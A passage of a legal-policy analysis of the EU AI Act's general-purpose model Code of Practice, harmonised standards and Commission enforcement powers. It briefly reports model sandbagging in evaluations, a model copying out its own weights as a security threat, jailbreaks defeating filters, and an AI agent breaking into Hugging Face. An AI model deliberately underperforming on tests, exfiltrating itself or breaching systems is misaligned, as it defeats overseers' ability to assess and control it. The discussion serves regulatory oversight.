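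The Commission declared the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). By then 26 companies had signed, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. The list has since shrunk, and in September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, and is still not on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

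Most signatories probably have no model covered by the safety and security chapter. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs say in an accompanying statement that they assumed only about five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They also warn that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urge the Commission to keep the systemic-risk category narrow.

### Cyber offence, step by step

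Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section signs the Code. One risk it must address is cyber offence, meaning that the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The steps below follow the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but the provider's limits and test results are invented.

#### From the framework to the decision on release

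The company first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For cyber offence, the framework must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, the company might set its top tier at solving 25% of a set of very hard hacking tasks without human help. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

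The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

Next, the company identifies the systemic risks that its model poses. It has to look for a wide range of risks, including those to public health and the democratic process, and the Code names four that every signatory must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The company writes scenarios for each risk. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find a flaw in software that hospitals use and attacks hundreds of hospitals at once.

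The company then analyses the risk by collecting outside information, such as records of past attacks, and testing the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the gang in the scenario would be. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack might otherwise be mistaken for one that can't. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test.

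Independent outsiders must also test the model unless the company searched early for qualified testers and found none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

The company uses all this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number, but the Code also accepts a word such as "moderate". Judge Collyer expected far more than that of the US stability council in the MetLife case.

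The company now decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements to the model. If the model solves 20% of the hacking tasks and the margin is ten percentage points, the company should treat the model as having reached the 25% tier. When a risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue developing or releasing the model until it has reduced the risk. It may also have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. This requirement resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but Anthropic and its main American rivals have all signed the Code.

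#### Safeguards, reports and incidents

To reduce the risk, the company could filter users' requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or limit full access to vetted security researchers. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions) and suit the way the company distributes the model. Filters offer little protection if anyone can download the model, because users can run it without them. Once the safeguards are in place, the company repeats the assessment.

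The company must also protect the model's weights, since a stolen copy would run without any filters. At a minimum, its security must be designed to stop a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as dishonest insiders and a model that tries to copy itself out. The company needs to plan for state-backed hackers only if it expects them to attack. Protection against such hackers seemed out of reach when Anthropic rewrote its policy, so this part of the Code may give the largest developers the most room for interpretation. The Code does not require a company to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one whose weights are freely available.

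A company must give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. The report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. For example, the company might write that its reasoning about cyber offence fails if somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats the filters. The report also contains the results of all relevant tests and, for each test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first. It normally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

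The company must also decide who inside it answers for cyber offence, which the Code covers in Commitment 8.

If an attack happens anyway, the deadline for a first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

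The Act requires a report only "without undue delay". Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Code's five-day deadline seems designed for events of this kind. The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved an incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

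### What signing changes in law

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Article 53(4) applies to the duties of all general-purpose providers, and Article 55(2) to the systemic-risk duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* adds that those means should be effective and proportionate, and may include reporting to the AI Office.

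Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and Hacker and colleagues say it does. The Commission wrote in its answers on the Act that even a code it had formally approved for the whole EU would not create one. Lawmakers have since removed the Commission's power to give such approval, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes.

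The lack of a presumption of compliance would matter in a dispute. Suppose the company follows every measure on cyber offence, but the Commission's tests show that the model readily helps beginners break into power companies' computer systems. The Commission can still find that the company broke Article 55, and the company can't argue that following the Code shifts the burden of proof to the Commission.

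A company can also depart from the Code without breaking the Act. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the seventh day has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but under the Act a court would ask whether seven days was "undue delay". The court would probably give the Code heavy weight, because the signatory had agreed that five days was reasonable.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
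| How does it show that it complies? | It can point to the Code and show that it follows it | It has to explain its own measures and why they are adequate |
| Does it get a presumption of conformity? | No | No |
| What does the Commission concentrate on? | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Can the Commission still find a breach of the Act? | Yes, even if the company followed the Code | Yes |
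| Can the Code affect the size of a fine? | The Commission may take the company's commitments into account in its favour | The company has no such commitments to offer |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission announced that it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. The main benefit of signing is therefore predictability, because a signatory knows what the AI Office will ask about and can organise its records accordingly. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI publicly set out how its practices match the Code.

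The Code still has some influence over companies that refuse to sign it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories choose. As a non-signatory, Meta is free to test its models for hacking ability in its own way, but it would have to explain its choices more than a signatory would. If it did no outside testing at all, the AI Office could reasonably ask why it considered its rivals' practice unnecessary.

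### Companies still set their own limits

Critics can object that the Code, like the voluntary frameworks, lets each company decide how much risk is too much. In the cyber example, the Code does not fix the top tier at 25% of the hacking tasks. A competitor could set its limit at 60%, or choose different tasks, and release a model that the first company would have held back.

GovAI finds a related problem in how providers handle biological risks. Providers have considerable discretion over their tests and use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. They also pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected users get a model with fewer restrictions. The same criticism would apply to cyber offence if a provider tested only its public model but gave security researchers a version that is better at hacking.

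The Code's defenders point out that a company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, which sees the unredacted framework and can compare it with others. The company must also add a safety margin and define its tiers precisely enough to measure whether a model has reached them. These requirements are stricter than the White House or Seoul commitments, under which no regulator had a right to ask for a company's reasoning.

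Precise limits would also become outdated quickly. Soder and Prović (2025) discuss this trade-off between making rules specific and keeping them useful as the technology changes in *From Code to Compliance*. If the experts had based a limit on the hacking tests of early 2025, every leading model might now easily exceed it. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI can change a lot in two years, so the Code would still have to rely on general wording between reviews.

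The AI Office has begun to narrow the companies' discretion through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office addressed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept a risk because other models already pose a similar one. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the Office accepts such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The Office also said that companies can include data on how people use a model in their monitoring after release.

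Restricting these clauses addresses an important loophole, similar to the one in Anthropic's earlier policy, but it does not settle where the thresholds should be. Letting companies choose their test methods seems reasonable while the science is still developing. Letting them choose the acceptable level of danger is harder to defend, because most of the people a cyberattack would harm are not their customers. The Commission can still disagree with a company's limit, because Article 55 applies regardless of what the company's framework permits.

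### Do benchmarks test for the risks that the Code lists?

A company can only apply its tiers if it has tests that measure the right abilities. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure those abilities. They chose five benchmarks from those listed in the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. The five cover general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and social bias. They also included Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, which brought the total to 194,955 questions.

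Prandi and colleagues then used a language model to sort the questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as hacking, and tendencies are how it is inclined to behave, such as making things up. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the language model's sorting.

On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Everything else on the Code's list, including hacking and weapons, accounted for the remaining 7.2%. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

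The study shows that good scores on popular benchmarks reveal little about systemic risk. It doesn't show that companies have no tests for such risks, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which bear on hacking, and SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic used. Their collection also includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but developers report scores on only about 14,000 of them. Nearly all the rest are practice material, which could distort the percentages. The zeros are unaffected, because the full collection includes the questions on which developers report scores.

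Under the Code, a company cannot rely on benchmarks alone, because a full assessment also requires open-ended testing. The suitable methods it lists include red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps human users. Prandi and colleagues limit their conclusion to benchmarks used "on their own". In the cyber example, the company would have to let skilled testers attack realistic systems with the model's help, which no multiple-choice test can replace.

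Benchmarks matter more for the "similarly safe or safer" exception. It lets a company release a new model without independent outside testing for a given risk if the company shows, among other things, that the model scores no higher than an already assessed model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability. If the benchmarks for that risk are poor, the two models could score the same despite a dangerous difference between them. The Code guards against this partly by requiring a wide safety margin and by denying the exception when the company knows of another reason to expect greater risk, but a company can't account for a difference its tests missed.

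### From a vague commitment to a checklist

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk at all levels of the company. That wording could cover anything from a line in a job description to a separate risk department, so the Code describes four responsibilities and an arrangement under which it presumes that a company has fulfilled the measure. The presumption does not extend to compliance with the AI Act. The last column shows what each responsibility could involve for cyber offence.

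| Responsibility | Who holds it in the arrangement | Possible task for cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | Question management about the decision to release the model |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities such as research or product development | Put the safeguards in place and lead the response to an attack |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | Check whether the hacking tests were good enough |
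| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Tell the board whether the whole process works |

Even this leaves room for argument, because it depends on terms such as "suitable" and "as appropriate". On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It interprets the text much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, looking first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose. It also draws on general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, and on good practice in other safety-critical industries. The report gives priorities for each measure in the commitment and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

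Suppose that a company's head of research also monitors its systemic risks. The Code's wording counts against this arrangement, since the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for research and product development. The surrounding text also counts against it, because it gives heads of research the separate task of owning the risk. The Code's purpose does too, because a person who wants to launch a model is badly placed to object to the launch. The company therefore can't use the presumption, although it could still try to show that its arrangement is clear and suitable. A small company would have more freedom, since the Code requires it only to have at least one person in management who supports and monitors the process.

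The AI Office is clarifying other loose terms in a similar way. The Code requires outside evaluators to be independent and "adequately qualified". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on what that should mean.

The October report does not amend the Code or bind anyone. But a signatory that ignores the checklist should expect questions, because the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code and has now published a detailed view of what following Commitment 8 involves. As in the French banking case, the signatory probably could not ask a court to annul the report and would have to wait for a decision against the signatory itself.

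The company would then have a decent argument, because Article 55 does not mention boards, risk officers or auditors. The Commission could not fine it merely for missing an item on the checklist. It would have to show that the gap left the company unable to assess or reduce systemic risk as the Act requires, for instance because nobody independent had checked the hacking tests before release.

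## Technical standards and common rules: which voluntary texts can become binding in the EU

The Commission can request harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards get a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which the Code of Practice does not give. The Commission can also impose common rules on every provider of general-purpose models, but only if the Code proves inadequate. So far it has done neither for models with systemic risk.

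### How a standard gains legal effect

The process starts when the European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the Commission, its officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only at that point.

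EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete these steps. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. The standard applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category separate from models with systemic risk. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives AI used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples of high-risk systems.

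CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. If the high-risk rules had already applied, the citation would have shifted the burden of proof on compliance from companies using the standard to the authorities, without any change to the standard itself.

The presumption may not cover this standard. Article 40 grants it for the requirements in one section of the Act's high-risk chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system is in the next section. However, the July 2026 amendment added a sentence to Article 40 that mentions a presumption for both sections, so a court would probably accept that the presumption applies.

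Applying a cited standard can also exempt a company from outside inspection. Under Article 43 (consolidated text by Osborne Clarke), the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may carry out its own assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. An independent assessor must check the system if the provider has applied them only in part, or if none exist and the Commission has not written a substitute.

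### Private drafting and public law

The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016 that a cited standard is part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (Case C-613/14), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell, and the building was damaged. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court held that it could, because the Commission had requested the standard, monitored its drafting and published its reference, and the standard implemented a directive.

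The Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was of good enough quality under ordinary sales law. A company that follows an AI standard could therefore benefit from the presumption under the AI Act and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

If standards are part of EU law, people should be able to read them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (Case C-588/21 P), two nonprofits asked the Commission for three standards on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these texts and claim copyright in them. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Without a copy of the standard, it is hard to rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that a product fails the standard or that the standard is defective. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects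 such standards.

That judgment opened up finished standards but not the drafting process. In December 2024, an organisation writing a report on AI standards asked the Commission for information on that process, and at a meeting in January 2025 it raised the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's power to refuse to cite a bad standard gives some protection, but it can't easily judge what a committee left out if outsiders never learn what the committee discussed.

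### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the Act's and requested a new standard instead, which became EN 18286. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the Act's quality management duty with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Neither standard covers the regulatory compliance strategy the Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still be useful evidence. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, which the Commission could then cite if it fitted the Act.

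The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary too. It groups a company's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) calls it a de facto global reference, but it has legal force only where a contract or a law refers to it. A Texas law, for example, gives companies a defence against some claims if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

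Levy and Perl object that neither the NIST framework nor the AI Act defines acceptable risk in numbers, whereas in aviation the probability of failure for a critical function such as flight control must be at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. They propose that an authority should set a maximum failure rate and that developers should prove statistically that their systems meet it. For example, if a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent random tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company with 300 passes and no failures can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. For a limit of one in a million, it would need about three million passes without a failure.

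A harmonised standard would be a natural place for such a number. But the method Levy and Perl recommend measures random failures and excludes deliberate attacks. It would suit a braking system better than a model that criminals try to use for hacking, because attackers will keep looking for the rare prompt that works.

### Late standards and the postponed high-risk rules

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, they agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts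 would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The plan also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned this could undermine consensus. The Commission kept up the pressure at a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. By late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one of these standards the Commission had cited.

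Many companies had expected to comply by following the standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Without them, a company selling recruitment software would have to decide for itself how accurate the software must be, and might have to redo the work when the standard appeared.

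Lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
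| AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble also cites member states' delays in setting up national authorities as a cause, so standards were only part of the problem. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once it decided that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, so another delay in the standards would not postpone the rules unless lawmakers amended the Act again.

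The postponement could in effect exempt some systems permanently. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. It was reasonable to give companies time to prepare, but as a result, a delay in a voluntary text postponed binding law.

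The duties for models with systemic risk were not postponed. They had applied since August 2025 without a harmonised standard, largely because the Code of Practice gave companies something to follow.

### No standard yet for models with systemic risk

As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research, so no harmonised standard for models with systemic risk is being developed. The Commission refers providers to the Code instead. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but for these models only "as applicable", so it has some discretion. Osborne Clarke finds it unclear whether the July amendment replaced that passage. The amending text adds a subparagraph without deleting one, so the duty probably survives.

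Companies might wait years for a standard even if the Commission requested one now. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, and at that pace a standard requested in December 2026 would take effect in May 2030. Tests for dangerous capabilities could change several times before then, which is a good reason not to fix them in a standard yet. But until a standard takes effect, even a careful provider of a model with systemic risk cannot get a presumption of conformity.

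#### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself if the standards bodies fail. It can adopt these "common specifications" by implementing act when two conditions are met:

1. The Commission has requested a standard, and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, did not follow the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights.
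2. The Commission has not cited a standard on the subject and does not expect to do so within a reasonable period.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are closer to binding because a company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them when it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

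For high-risk systems, the missed deadlines met the first condition. The second was harder to meet because CEN and CENELEC were rushing to finish their drafts. The Commission cannot currently use this route for models with systemic risk because it has never made the request that Article 41 requires.

### The end of "general validity" for codes

Until July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code of practice by implementing act under Article 56(6) and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Commission declared the 2025 Code adequate without using this power, which the amendment then removed.

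Approval would probably not have made the Code compulsory for companies that had refused to sign, such as Meta, although the term "general validity" suggests that it would. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let a provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" show that it complies by other adequate means. That option would have had no purpose if approval had made a code compulsory. Approval would more plausibly have confirmed throughout the EU that providers could rely on the code.

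Lawmakers explained the change in Recital 41 of the amending regulation. They wanted the Commission to adopt uniform conditions only where "strictly necessary", to make the Act easier to apply. They also reasoned that codes do not need formal approval because they give no presumption of conformity. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A provider that follows the Code can still use it as evidence, but approval would have required a vote by member states and produced a legal act that a court could review. Now the Commission makes the assessment alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the member states' opinion, given through the European AI Board. The amendment also left the words "approved code of practice" in Articles 53 and 55, although nobody can now approve a code in the old sense. Courts will probably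 read "approved" as "assessed as adequate", as the recital suggests.

### From an inadequate code to a binding rule

The amendment kept Article 56(9), which allows the Commission to adopt common rules for applying Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could have used this power if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, but that condition was not met. It can still do so if the AI Office, which legally means the Commission, finds the code inadequate after assessing it.

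The wording suggests that the Commission can reassess the Code, even though it declared it adequate in August 2025. The deadline appears in the part of the sentence about an unfinished code, and Article 56(6) requires regular monitoring of whether codes achieve their objectives. A company might still argue that the Commission was allowed only one assessment. To reach a different conclusion, the Commission would need to explain what had changed.

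Suppose that in 2027 the Commission compares how companies handle cyber offence and finds that their tests and risk limits differ so much that following the Code no longer shows that a provider has assessed the risk properly. A binding rule could then be made as follows.

1. The Commission asks the AI Board for its opinion and publishes its own assessment that the Code is inadequate.
2. It drafts an implementing act. The draft could require every provider of a model with systemic risk to run a common set of hacking tests before release and report the results in the same format. It could not make providers obtain a licence, because an implementing act cannot create a new duty. A single risk limit for all companies would be open to challenge, since lawyers could disagree about whether it merely gives detail to the duty to mitigate risk.
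3. A committee of officials from the member states votes on the draft.
4. If the vote allows it, the Commission adopts the act and publishes it in the Official Journal. The tests then bind signatories and non-signatories alike, including Meta if it has such a model on the EU market.

The vote follows what EU law calls the examination procedure. A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

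| Result in the committee | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | It must adopt the act |
| Qualified majority against | It cannot adopt the draft, but it can amend it or turn to an appeal committee |
| Neither | It may normally adopt the act, but not if most member states oppose it or if it concerns, for example, the protection of human health or safety |

If 16 states with 60% of the population supported the hacking tests, the draft would miss the population threshold. The Commission could normally still adopt it if fewer than 14 states were opposed. But attacks on hospitals endanger patients, so a state could argue that the rules protect human safety and that the Commission may not adopt them without a qualified majority in favour. The Commission could then take the draft to the appeal committee, also made up of member states, and adopt it unless a qualified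 majority there opposed it.

Because these rules would be binding, a provider would have about two months from publication to ask the EU's General Court to annul them, for instance by arguing that the tests go beyond what Article 55 requires.

The Commission has reason to avoid this path, because declaring the Code inadequate would also hurt the companies that signed it. Recital 41 supports reliance only on codes assessed as adequate. The AI Office would probably try to revise the Code first, and signatories that want to keep it would have a reason to accept stricter wording. A company that never signed would be under less pressure, because the Commission cannot use Article 56(9) to extend the Code's contents to everyone while the Code remains adequate.

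## EU enforcement powers from August 2026: from a model evaluation to a mitigation order

The European Commission can act against a single model without first writing a rule for every company. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act have allowed it to demand information from a provider, test its model, require changes and fine a provider that refuses. Much of the procedure is in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

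### Asking for information

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can also request information for the scientific panel if the panel gives good reasons.

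Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more of these requests. He also reports a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access to a model. *Article 101* has no such lower tier. Its maximum of 3% of turnover or €15 million also applies to these failures, although any fine must be proportionate.

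### Testing the model

If documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on two grounds:

- to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has supplied is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

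CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, argued in its comments on the draft implementing regulation that access to a model should be a last resort. This position fits an evaluation of compliance but is harder to reconcile with the second ground for an evaluation, which does not require the Commission to ask for documents first.

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission's decision must state what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation.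 The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute supported this breadth. His *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by the model. Evaluators who have the weights can look for hidden abilities in ways that are impossible through an API, such as training the model further on the task. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test versions without safeguards. The final text doesn't include one, but employees normally have such versions for their own safety tests, so the Commission can probably demand them anyway.

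There was sharper disagreement about the provider's logs. The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk welcomed this because a provider that watches the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 demands. Both concerns are reasonable. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" logging. The final text keeps only "disable", which narrows the power a little. Most people on both sides would probably accept a test environment in which the Commission held the logs.

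#### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and each expert must declare their interests. Uuk considers 12 months short, since the European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But he also proposed waiving restrictions on past ties until August 2028, because so few qualified people work outside the AI companies.

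A provider can object to an expert, which the draft did not allow. Few objections are likely to succeed, because the Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does, because a right to inspect weights is of little use without people who know what to look for. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

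### What evidence justifies a mitigation measure

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation measures, if testing under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level;
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

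The Act does not define the test in point (b), but its wording narrows the possibilities. The concern must arise from an evaluation under Article 92. A newspaper report, an incident or an alert from the scientific panel can lead to an evaluation but can't replace one. "Concern" requires less than proof that harm will happen, while "substantiated" rules out a theoretical worry. The risk also has to meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the evidence should cover three things:

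1. The model makes a serious harm markedly more likely or more severe than older models do.
2. The provider's safeguards do not reliably prevent it.
3. The harm could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale through products built on the model.

A high score on a hacking benchmark would support only the first of these, and weakly. A controlled experiment would be much better evidence if it showed that beginners break into realistic networks far more often with the model's help, especially with the safeguards switched on.

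A court would probably leave the technical judgement largely to the Commission. But since the 2005 merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval*, EU courts have checked in complex cases whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. An evaluation that tested only an unprotected version of the model might fail that check if the provider showed that nobody outside the company can use that version.

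Only point (b) requires an evaluation, although point (c) allows far more drastic measures. Read literally, the text lets the Commission request a withdrawal without having evaluated the model. A court would be unlikely to accept that in an ordinary case, because a measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and EU law requires it to be proportionate. The gap could matter in an emergency, when there is no time for a full evaluation.

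### Whether a "request" binds the provider

A provider must take the measures the Commission requests under Article 93, although the word "request" suggests it may decline. The obligation follows from Article 101, which lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". Article 93 itself does not state the obligation, whereas Articles 91 and 92 say that the provider "shall supply" the requested information or access. The Act's preamble also mentions fines for ignoring requested measures, in the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and makes every Commission decision under the Act open to court review.

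The request is therefore binding in substance. Unlike the gambling recommendation that Belgium challenged, it carries a penalty for noncompliance, so a provider could probably ask a court to annul it.

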